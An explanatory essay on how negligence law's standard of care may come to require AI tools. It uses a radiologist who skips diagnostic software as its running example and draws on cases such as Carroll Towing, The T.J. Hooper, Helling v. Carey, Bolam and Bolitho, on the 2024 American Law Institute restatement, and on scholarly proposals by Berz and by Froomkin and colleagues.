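# How the legal standard of care rises as AI raises the baseline of competence

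## Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that requires a person who carelessly injures someone else to pay for the injury. In England and the United States, judges have developed most of it case by case. To decide whether a defendant was careless, a court compares the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, which is the care that a reasonable person, or a reasonable member of the defendant's profession, would have taken in the circumstances. As AI makes better performance inexpensive and common, conduct that once met the standard can fall short of it.

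Suppose a radiologist reads a patient's chest scan without running the hospital's AI software, which marks suspicious spots on such images. The radiologist sees nothing wrong and sends the patient home. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was already visible on the first scan and has since spread. The radiologist was not tired or rushed, and used the method that radiologists had used for decades. Vos (2024) gave almost the same example, of a doctor who refuses to use an available AI tool for diagnosing cancer, in *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*. He gave this speech to negligence lawyers as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He thought that doctors might be liable as much for not using such a tool as for using it wrongly.

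### What the patient has to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that a claimant in the US must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed a duty, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives much the same list for English law.

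Duty concerns who must be careful towards whom. Motorists owe care to pedestrians and other drivers, and doctors owe it to their patients. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants seldom contest duty, since modern courts read it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But a passer-by generally need not rescue a stranger, and people generally have no duty to stop third parties from doing harm unless they have added to the danger. The rule on third parties matters to any company whose products criminals might misuse.

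Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the radiologist's failure to use a tool does not get the same leniency as other failures to act. Once a doctor is treating a patient, leaving a tool unused is part of the care the doctor gives, and a court judges the quality of that care as a whole.

Carelessness supports a negligence claim only if it causes harm. Choi points out that a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing may get a traffic ticket but cannot be sued for negligence. Courts readily treat bodily injury and property damage as harm. They are more reluctant when the claimant has only lost money, although Choi notes an exception for professional malpractice, so a client can sue a lawyer whose mistake caused only financial loss.

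The patient must also show but-for causation, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. In this case, the patient must prove that the software would have marked the tumour, that the radiologist would have acted on the mark, and that earlier treatment would have helped. American courts also require proximate cause, which rules out injuries that were unforeseeable or too remote from the breach. The claimant must prove that each element is more likely than not, which can be a serious obstacle where software is involved. A commentator quoted in New England Biz Law Update (2026) says that clients are not yet suing lawyers for failing to use AI partly because it is hard to show that a particular tool, with a particular prompt, would have changed the outcome.

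### The reasonable person

AI bears most directly on the element of breach. Courts judge breach objectively, comparing the defendant with a reasonable person doing the same thing and making no allowance for the defendant's own clumsiness or inexperience. In Choi's example, a newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as a professional racing driver. Berz gives two reasons for the objective standard. It lets people rely on a common baseline of conduct from strangers without investigating each of them, and it spares judges the hopeless task of fitting a separate duty to every defendant's psychology and experience.

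Courts make exceptions for children and people with disabilities. They also require a defendant who knows more than the ordinary person to act on that knowledge. A radiologist who knew from the hospital's own trials that the software caught tumours that colleagues missed would have a weaker defence than one who had never heard of the trials.

Reasonable conduct can differ from usual conduct. Choi describes the modern test as a shift from how people ordinarily behave to how they should behave. English judges weigh the likelihood of harm, its seriousness, the burden of taking precautions and the social value of the defendant's activity. Berz calls this a framework for judgment, not a formula. American lawyers do have a rule of thumb for part of it, the Hand formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

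People who profess a special skill are held to the standard of an ordinary skilled member of their profession. A court would therefore compare the radiologist with a competent radiologist rather than with an ordinary person. This demands more skill than the general test, but it also gives the profession a large say in what counts as enough. In the leading English case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries when doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint. Medical practice varied at the time, and the hospital was not liable because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what its doctors had done. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) tightened the rule a little by requiring the opinion on which a doctor relies to have a logical basis. Berz reads the two cases together to mean that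 a claimant can argue that new research or better technology has made a medical consensus out of date. Our patient would need to make this argument if most radiologists still worked without the software.

American courts traditionally deferred even more, judging doctors by what doctors customarily do. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes this as a privilege that only professionals enjoyed. The American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law many courts follow, has moved away from custom and now defines reasonable care as conduct that medical peers regard as competent. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes the change as a shift from customary practice towards reasonable medical care. In principle, a radiologist's peers could now testify that competent colleagues should have run the software even if many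 did not.

### The same test, different conduct

Lawyers use the phrase "standard of care" in two senses, which Berz distinguishes, and much confusion about AI comes from mixing them up. In one sense it means the benchmark, the reasonable person or the reasonable doctor, which stays the same. In the other it means the actions that the benchmark requires, such as using or not using AI, which change as society's legitimate expectations change. When people say that AI "raises the standard of care", they mean the required actions. A scan reading that was acceptable last year can therefore be a breach this year without a court inventing a new test or a legislature passing a law.

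The English case of *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows how new knowledge could raise the standard of care long before AI. A hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see, and the contaminated injections paralysed two patients. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because doctors did not yet know of the danger in 1947, when the accident happened. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". But he added that textbooks had since carried a warning, and that a hospital which continued the practice after it could hardly complain if a court held it negligent. The benchmark was the reasonable hospital at both dates, but a reasonable hospital would act differently once the danger was known.

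The claim over the scan also depends on when the radiologist read it. If the software was still a research prototype, the claim would almost certainly fail. It would look much stronger if by then regulators had approved the software, most hospitals had bought it and professional guidelines recommended it. Because a lawsuit can take years, the court would have to disregard any better tools that had arrived since the reading. This is harder with AI than it was with glass ampoules because AI improves so quickly.

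English legal opinion has largely settled on treating AI this way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce would ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context, and would decide using professional guidance and expert evidence about what competent practitioners do. It regards AI as a tool like any other and sees no need for legislation. In his speech two years earlier, Vos predicted that the recognised practices of every profession would one day include using AI.

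Commentators disagree about how closely the standard of care should follow the technology. Berz argues that a doctor need not use a system merely because it outperforms doctors on average. The duty depends on what a human decision-maker can reasonably be expected to understand and act on, which depends in turn on whether institutions have validated the tool and explained it adequately. Choi expects a similar lag for AI engineers, who would have to know the techniques commonly used in their field but would not have to adopt new research that is not yet established in practice. Judges have so far had little occasion to decide how quickly the standard should rise. Vos wrote in his foreword to the taskforce's statement that few cases on liability for AI had reached the courts. Most of what lawyers say about a duty to use AI is therefore prediction from older cases.

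### Strict liability and regulation

Negligence matters most between people who have not already agreed who will bear a loss. Where no contract exists, it often determines who pays for harm that nobody intended, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Negligence has two main alternatives.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care. Hospitals are not strictly liable for missed tumours. If they were, the patient would still have to prove that missing the tumour caused the harm, but nobody would need to ask what a reasonable radiologist would have done, so a rising standard of care would not affect the claim. The most common example of strict liability is products liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injuries that a defective product causes. One justification, according to the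 Congressional Research Service, is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer can.

The law is unsettled on whether AI software counts as a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many American courts have confined products liability to tangible things, while some have recently extended it to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed the part of the claim based on what the chatbot had expressed. In Britain, according to the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation*, people usually bear their own losses if nobody was at fault, with an exception for AI built into a tangible product. Even strict products liability is less strict in practice than its name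 suggests. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of products liability, so a court deciding whether a design was defective may ask much the same question as in a negligence case.

Regulators can set out what a company or professional must do and enforce it before anyone is hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a provider must draw up detailed technical documentation before it puts a high-risk AI system on the market. Such a rule tells people in advance what they must do, which negligence law does only vaguely. But the rule stays as written until it is amended, whereas a court can apply the reasonable-person test to a technology that did not exist when the test was framed. Regulation also affects negligence cases in the United States, where breaking a safety statute can itself prove negligence, while following an official standard is, in Choi's account, persuasive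 but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers because it is flexible enough to cover a technology with so many uses and can take account of benefits to the wider public that strict liability might discourage. But he considers liability after the event inadequate on its own, and also calls for regulation in advance. He writes that ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

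### Frontier models and training compute

The developers he discusses build a different sort of system from the typical scan reader. An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train a narrow model on data from one domain, and it can diagnose disease or steer a car, but not both. They first train foundation models on enormous collections of text and other data, and these models can then write software, answer medical questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so it can lose that status when better models appear. Statutes usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute measures a model's abilities only indirectly, but it gives legislators a number they can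 use as a threshold.

The reasonable-person test governs what people who could use AI, such as doctors, lawyers, drivers and operators of computer systems, owe to those their mistakes would injure. It also governs what the companies that build the most capable models owe to the public, but courts have much less evidence of what reasonable care means for these companies. A court can learn what a competent radiologist does from thousands of radiologists and many guidelines, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their safety practices are still changing.

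## How a new technology becomes legally required

A court can find that reasonable care required a particular tool even if no statute or regulator required it. American and English judges have reasoned this way about ship radios, eye tests and hospital referrals, and a person injured because someone did not use an AI system could make the same arguments. Judges weigh the tool's cost against the harm it prevents, and consider how much it matters that others in the same line of work also did without it.

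### Cost and benefit

The Hand formula takes its name from Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, six barges moored in New York harbour broke loose after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull, and she sank with her cargo. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, because carelessness would reduce what the owner could recover from the other companies.

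Hand thought no general rule could settle when an attendant had to be aboard a barge. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent in omitting a precaution if B was less than P multiplied by L. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P, so whether an attendant's absence is negligent can depend on the conditions that day. Hand also counted the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, unless the attendant had an excuse. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

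An AI tool usually reduces a risk without removing it, so its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose that a missed diagnosis causes $100,000 of harm and that a tool lowers the chance of a miss by 0.0005, or five in every 10,000 uses. Each use then prevents $50 of expected harm (0.0005 × $100,000), so the formula requires the tool at a price of $20 per use but not at $80. False alarms add to the cost, because doctors have to check them and some patients undergo needless tests. If they add $15 per use, the $20 tool costs $35 in total, which is still less than $50, and the duty remains. But if the tool lowers the chance of a miss by only 0.0002, the benefit falls to $20 and the duty disappears. The same software could have this smaller benefit in a different hospital, since specialists who rarely miss anything gain less from it.

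Price changes faster than any other number in this calculation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five standard tests of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an AI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

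If the $80 tool followed this trend, it would cost about $42 after one quarter and $22 after two. Including the cost of false alarms, the total would be $57 and then $37, falling below the $50 benefit after about four months. A hospital that was right not to use the software in January could therefore be negligent if it still wasn't using it in June, even though only the price had changed.

Actual prices will not follow the trend exactly. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found annual declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A hospital also has to install the software,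 test it on its own patients and train its staff, and the cost of that work does not fall 13-fold each year.

The burden cannot fall below these other costs. In the example, software that cost nothing to run would still generate $15 of false alarms per use, so the formula would require it only if it lowered the chance of a miss by more than 0.00015. Once running costs are small, a further fall in price barely helps the claimant, and the parties argue about accuracy instead.

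Rapid change can even raise the burden. Suppose the hospital spends $200,000 to install and test one version of the software. Over 10,000 scans, that is $20 a scan, and adding the cost of false alarms brings the total to the same $35 as before. If the vendor replaces the version after 2,000 scans, installation and testing cost $100 a scan, and the hospital would have been right to wait. The same arithmetic limits any duty to upgrade. A hospital that already has a good tool should compare the new version with the old one, because an improvement of 0.0001 is worth only $10 per use.

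Courts seldom have figures this exact. Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to clarify the idea, and in the same opinion he left open whether custom should determine if an attendant had to sleep aboard. Without reliable numbers, common practice in the trade is often the best evidence of which precautions are worth their cost.

### When a whole trade lags behind

Hand had already considered the limits of custom in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tug *Hooper* and another tug were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast towards New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day, and each lost the last barge in its tow. A weather station had broadcast a warning of strengthening winds the evening they passed the breakwater. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board were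 the masters' own and did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning.

Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, and the court had to decide whether that excused the others for not doing so. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so imperative that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

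Later courts have quoted these sentences many times, though the decision did not depend on them. Hand found that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He thought a court could then say that the tugs with radios were right and the others too slack. The evidence was also unusually good. A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if someone maintained it, and gave a tug warnings it could not get any other way. The master of the second tug testified that he would have turned in to shelter if he had heard the forecast.

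The case means that a claimant does not have to wait until most of a trade has adopted an AI tool. It may be enough that a few careful competitors use it, which could happen within weeks of its release. Proving that the tool was reliable is likely to be harder. A 1928 radio changed little from month to month, but a vendor can change an AI model's behaviour with an update, so evidence that one version was reliable may be of little use in judging another. The masters' broken radios are also comparable to the personal AI accounts that employees use at work. An employer that neither supplies nor supervises those accounts would find it hard to argue that it had provided the tool.

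### The special position of doctors

American doctors escaped this rule for most of the twentieth century. According to Peters, courts had judged them by ordinary principles at the century's start, and their exemption grew as their social standing rose. Defenders of the exemption did not want lay jurors condemning treatments that most doctors give, and they trusted doctors, unlike railways or carmakers, to put public safety ahead of profit. Some states still defer to medical custom. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision that customary care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

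Under a strict custom rule, AI would become legally necessary only after most doctors had adopted it, and a claimant would still have to prove how many had. Peters notes that expert witnesses often have no idea what proportion of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did, and that one physician-lawyer proposed national surveys to find out. A survey of AI use would be out of date almost as soon as it came out.

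The Supreme Court of Washington State broke most sharply with the rule in Justice Hunter's opinion in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, a disease in which pressure gradually destroys the optic nerve. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with two or three in 100 older people. Although the doctors had followed standard practice, the court held them negligent as a matter of law, without sending the question back to a jury, because the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

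Hunter quoted *The T.J. Hooper* but did not work through the costs and benefits that the Hand formula compares. If losing one's sight is a $1 million harm, a one in 25,000 chance of preventing it is worth $40, so testing is required under the formula only if it costs less than $40 per young patient, including repeat tests and follow-up. Hunter reasoned instead that the one patient in 25,000 with glaucoma deserved the same protection as patients over age 40. His reasoning left out the cost of testing the other 24,999.

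Justice Utter, concurring in *Helling v. Carey*, was uneasy that a finding of negligence seemed to put moral blame on doctors who had taken every usual precaution. He also tried to define when a court could demand more than a profession does. He had in mind a disease that a simple, well-known and harmless test can detect definitively, that doctors can stop if they find it early, and that does irreversible damage if they don't. Most diagnostic AI would fail these conditions because it produces false alarms and a doctor has to judge whether each finding it flags is real.

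Few other courts have followed *Helling* in declaring a whole specialty negligent as a matter of law, but the idea that medical custom should not be conclusive has spread much further. By 2000, Peters reports, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a test of what a reasonable physician would do. Standard jury instructions in most states now use some version of that test. Even where custom is formally decisive, trial judges often let experts testify that care was unacceptable without asking them what most doctors do.

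### A tool that is still spreading

Judge Farrell's opinion in *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center* (1990) is a more useful precedent for AI than *Helling*, because it concerned equipment that hospitals were still adopting. LaVerne Thompson, a healthy 36-year-old woman, had minor surgery under general anaesthetic in November 1987. Her lawyers alleged that the nurse-anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into her oesophagus instead of her windpipe. The staff watched her chest and listened for breath sounds, but did not realise that she was short of oxygen until she had suffered catastrophic brain damage. A capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, would have shown the problem early, but the hospital had not supplied one. The anaesthetic staff settled during the trial, and the jury awarded Thompson about $4.6 million against the hospital.

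On appeal, the hospital argued that the claimants' expert had no adequate basis for saying that the standard of care required the device. *From the Literature* (Cass, 1991) describes the mixed evidence. The expert could name four large specialist hospitals, besides his own, that had capnographs. Harvard's teaching hospitals had called the monitoring "an emerging standard", while the American Society of Anesthesiologists had only "encouraged" it. The most damaging document was a request from the head of the hospital's own anaesthesia department, written about ten months before the operation. He asked the hospital to buy capnographs and have them working by July 1987, and warned that without them it would fall short of the national standard.

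The appeals court upheld the verdict because it found enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that a prudent hospital of this type would have supplied a capnograph in 1987. It did not rule that every hospital needed one. The court applied a national standard, so the hospital could not defend itself by citing the practice of nearby hospitals. A small rural clinic would have had a better argument, since the court compared the hospital with other large specialist hospitals.

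In a similar case about AI, professional guidance could support a claim even if it didn't require the software, and so could a department's unsuccessful request for it. The hospital's pilot studies could be stronger evidence if they showed that the software caught errors staff had missed. Insurers can also speed up adoption. Cass reports that a Massachusetts insurer offered lower premiums to anaesthetists who agreed to use capnographs and blood-oxygen monitors, and that 97% of those it insured had both within six months. A similar offer for AI could turn a minority practice into a custom before any court had heard a case about it.

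### How English courts treat a doctor's reasons

An English claimant would find it harder to win on the evidence in the Washington case. Under *Bolam*, a hospital without the new device could defend itself by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion considered the older methods acceptable, even if another responsible body had moved on. The claimant would then have to attack the logic of that opinion under *Bolitho*. As Berz explains, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said in *Bolitho* that a reasonable view presupposes that the experts have weighed the relative risks and benefits. This resembles Hand's comparison, although a court need not repeat it with figures. The test is easy for the defence to pass, and the defendant won in *Bolitho* itself, where a child died after a doctor did not put in a breathing tube.

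*Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) is the English case that comes closest to recognising a duty to use diagnostic technology. A family doctor visited a man who was still unwell after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital for a full examination. The man had a dangerous bleed inside his skull. Expert evidence supported the doctor, and such a bleed was unlikely, but the courts found the doctor negligent. Berz cites the case to show that judges will examine a failure to use available diagnostic technology when a small chance of very serious harm makes that failure logically indefensible.

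The hospital's equipment in *Marriott* was established, and the doctor needed only to refer the patient to it. A court would have more trouble applying the same reasoning to an AI system that appeared a few months before the injury, because experts could give sensible reasons for waiting. They might say that there had been too few trials, that the trial patients were unlike their own, or that the system had been updated since the last study. These reasons weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, a lack of testing is a logical reason to wait only until the tool has been tested.

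Clinical guidelines may settle many cases before a court has to compare expert opinions. Berz notes that English judges increasingly rely on guidance from bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments. Following the guidance is strong evidence of reasonable practice unless it is plainly flawed, and a doctor who departs from it needs to explain why. A guideline that recommends an AI tool could therefore create something close to a duty to use it as soon as the guideline is published. Until the institute revises it, an old guideline that does not mention the tool could protect doctors who don't use it.

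### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute's new restatement of medical malpractice law, which its members approved in May 2024, judges doctors by what their medical peers regard as competent. This moves American law some way from custom without going as far as *Helling*. Peters quotes a comment in the draft saying that where usual practice falls below what the profession regards as competent, it should be no defence that many other doctors provide equally poor care. One of the draft's illustrations shows that a patient can challenge an obsolete custom.

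Peters, who advised the drafters, supports the change because medical practice can lag far behind medical knowledge. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only a quarter of patients were getting the recommended number of tests each year. The doctors of the other three quarters were meeting the standard of care under a custom rule, but under the restatement a patient could call experts to testify that competent doctors knew to test more often.

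The drafters did not want jurors inventing medical standards, and Peters suspects this is why they avoided the phrase "reasonable physician". An early draft presumed that customary practice was correct. Lawyers who represent patients objected strongly, and the drafters removed that presumption in January 2024, though the comments still described customary practice as usually competent. Peters thinks the fear of juries is misplaced. In the studies he reviews, patients won only about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers thought they should have won, which suggests that jurors tend to give doctors the benefit of the doubt.

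For AI, the change matters most when radiologists already expect a competent colleague to use a tool that hospitals are still negotiating to buy. A patient injured then would lose under a custom rule but would have an argument under the restatement. A hospital that could not afford the tool could reply that the test compares providers in "the same or similar circumstances".

The restatement also lets doctors rebut a claim of negligence by showing that they complied with a relevant and authoritative practice guideline, which could slow the rise of the standard. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes that the restatement leaves open how to deal with guidelines of differing quality. A guideline that predates a useful AI tool could be authoritative but out of date. States may also adopt the new standard at different times, or only in part, and many courts will continue to rely heavily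 on prevailing practice for now.

In *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025), the law professor David Simon expects AI to change the standard of care "in fits and starts", one subspecialty at a time. An executive at a large malpractice insurer said in the same article that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. Nobody therefore knows how readily judges will accept that peers' opinion of AI is more favourable than their practice suggests.

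### Judging conduct by its date

Whichever argument a claimant uses, the court has to apply it to the facts as they stood when the defendant acted, as the Court of Appeal did in *Roe v Minister of Health*. The same rule would protect a doctor who relied on an AI tool that experts considered sound at the time, even if they later found a serious flaw in it.

The rule can be hard to follow. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", although the barges had sunk in 1928. If this was a slip, it probably made no difference, since one company was already supplying radios to its tugs. With AI, using the later price could decide the case. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a court that applied the price on the day of judgment to conduct four years earlier would understate the burden by a factor of thousands. Even a six-month error would make the tool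 look less than a third as expensive as it was.

A court must also decide how long a defendant should have to act on new knowledge. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of clothing workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise below the limit in official guidance at the time. The court restored the trial judge's decision that an ordinary employer could rely on the guidance until the late 1980s and then had about two years to provide protection. Two larger companies that had understood the danger sooner had to act several years earlier. Berz cites the case for this last point.

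Two years was a reasonable time to measure noise in factories and hand out ear protection. Over the same period an AI tool might go through several versions and fall in price more than a hundredfold, so a hospital that took two years to adopt it could install something obsolete. A court might allow less time, perhaps closer to the six months in which the Massachusetts anaesthetists got their monitors. It might also look at how the hospital made its decisions. A hospital that had reviewed the available tools every few months, and recorded the price, the accuracy and its reasons for waiting, could show what was reasonable on the day of the injury. One that had rejected AI years earlier and never looked again would have to defend that decision with evidence about software that no longer existed.

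## Doctors who do not use diagnostic AI

There is still little case law on AI liability, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms used a radiologist as its example of a professional who might be negligent for not using AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Taskforce thought a radiologist might be criticised for not using a system that was effective at finding tumours, especially if the decision did not withstand logical analysis. Lawyers disagree about how effective the system must be and who should decide whether it is good enough.

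### The argument from accuracy

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by the law professors Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau, predicts that existing malpractice law will require doctors to use a machine once it is demonstrably better than they are at some kind of diagnosis. "Better" here means that the machine makes significantly fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, without making more of the other kind, such as false alarms. One program described in the paper found 92.4% of breast-cancer tumours, compared with 73.2% for a human pathologist, but it also raised more false alarms than people did, so it would not clearly count as better.

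Older equipment offers precedents for a rising standard of care. In 1910 a Washington court would not treat the lack of an X-ray as decisive proof of negligence, because witnesses said that doctors took X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them, about a decade after the first clinical articles.

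Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to spread at least as quickly as new surgical techniques. A new technique requires training and can injure patients in unfamiliar ways, whereas a hospital can send a scan to a program running anywhere. The cost per patient should also be low once a developer has built the system. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million plus $1 million to install, but because so many patients share the cost, failing to use one is now malpractice in many cases.

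A court that declares a tool necessary on early evidence can make it hard for doctors to stop using it. Early studies suggested, for example, that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies cast doubt on these benefits, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts, and American hospitals still use the monitors in most births.

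### When the machine displaces the doctor

Froomkin and colleagues predict a duty to use AI but fear its consequences. At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. But the hospital must pay for both, and the obvious way to save money is to employ fewer doctors. Each remaining doctor checks more cases, less carefully, but is still liable. Overruling the machine also becomes risky, since a patient harmed as a result can point to the machine's better record. Fewer students then choose the specialty, and the profession gradually loses the skill.

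A shortage of radiologists could eventually harm diagnostic AI that learns from scans labelled by experts. If someone invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can read the new images with little difficulty, but the software needs new labelled examples, and there may be few radiologists left to label them. The old system could label the new images if patients had both kinds of scan, but with CT that would expose a very large number of people to extra radiation.

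The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment. A mistaken diagnosis would then lead to the same treatment every time, so the records would never show whether another treatment would have worked better. Hospitals can partly guard against this by following patients for years and recording which cancers appear after a clear scan. That method does not depend on anyone's reading of the image, but it is slow and cannot show the effects of treatments that nobody tried.

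To prevent this, they would define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. They considered protecting doctors who overrule a machine unless they are grossly negligent, but thought this would lead too many doctors to overrule it wrongly. They admit that their solution is expensive and might make care unaffordable for some patients. Courts would also have to decide what counts as "meaningful" review, which will be difficult if a hospital gives one doctor hundreds of scans a day.

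### Approval, endorsement and transparency

Berz would impose a legal duty to use a diagnostic AI tool only if regulators have approved it, a respected medical institution has endorsed it, and its developer has disclosed enough for doctors to judge when to rely on it. She rejects a duty based on accuracy alone. Her argument covers systems that analyse medical data, not chatbots.

Approval comes first because the law cannot require a doctor to use an unapproved device if doing so would itself be careless. But approval mainly concerns safety and technical compliance, while a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also considers whether a tool helps patients and is worth its cost before endorsing it. Berz's example is NICE's January 2024 guidance on AI software for stroke. Finally, doctors need to know what the developer intended the tool to do, where its training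 data came from and where it performs poorly.

Once a tool meets these conditions, Berz would expect doctors to use it and would require those who don't to explain why. A doctor could answer that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was built for, or that the patient had refused it after a proper explanation. Evidence of bias in the training data would also be a valid reason, but general unease or a few bad experiences would not. This follows how English courts already treat departures from clinical guidelines.

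A duty to use a tool is different from a duty to follow its advice. Berz would expect a doctor to follow the advice only if the tool also explained its conclusion in terms that make clinical sense. She illustrates the danger of simply deferring to a test with a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of women screened have cancer, then among 1,000 women the test correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 89. A woman with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, so a doctor who doubts the result will often be right.

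Berz wants a doctor to remain responsible for the diagnosis, as do Froomkin and colleagues. They differ mainly over who decides that a machine is good enough. The history of fetal monitoring favours Berz's position, since an institution can review the evidence more thoroughly than a jury and can withdraw a recommendation later. But institutions can be slow, and if a court waited for a NICE recommendation however strong the evidence was, the lack of one would protect doctors much as custom once did. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand refused to let a trade set its own standard.

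### Opaque software and opaque drugs

Berz also argues that opacity undermines the cost-benefit case for AI. To apply the Hand formula, a court needs a reasonable estimate of how much risk the tool removes. She thinks nobody can make that estimate for an individual patient without being able to examine the system's data or workings. But doctors prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how they work, and a court would be unlikely to excuse a doctor who withheld an effective drug for that reason.

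Berz replies that doctors can trust a drug because it has met clear standards of safety and effectiveness in trials, while the approval process for AI gives no comparable assurance. That is a good reason to distrust a poorly tested program. But Berz's argument also implies that a drug's trials justify its use, rather than any explanation of how it works. A randomised trial can also measure how many tumours a program finds, even if nobody understands how it finds them. Doctors are not fully transparent either. Froomkin and colleagues point out that people easily explain their decisions, but their explanations may be inaccurate.

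Opacity matters more when a hospital uses a tool on patients unlike those in the trial. Froomkin and colleagues describe a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It was generally more accurate than models built from known medical rules, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk because it did not account for the care they had received. Hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Doctors who relied on the program would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

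A diagnostic program's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients or a software update, whereas a drug is chemically the same in every hospital. The cost-benefit case for using a program is therefore strong when researchers have tested the same version on similar patients, and weaker when the version or the patients differ. A radiologist can look again at a spot that the software has circled, but can do much less to check a bare score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72". Not knowing how the software works is therefore a poor excuse for refusing to run it if it only points to places on a scan.

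### Doctors who are better than average

An AI system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. Berz would require the patient to show that the system's advantage was decisive for this doctor and this patient, which she thinks patients can rarely do. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, offers some support for her concern. It reports that one mammography program, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. The other 39% could reasonably say that the program was no better than they were.

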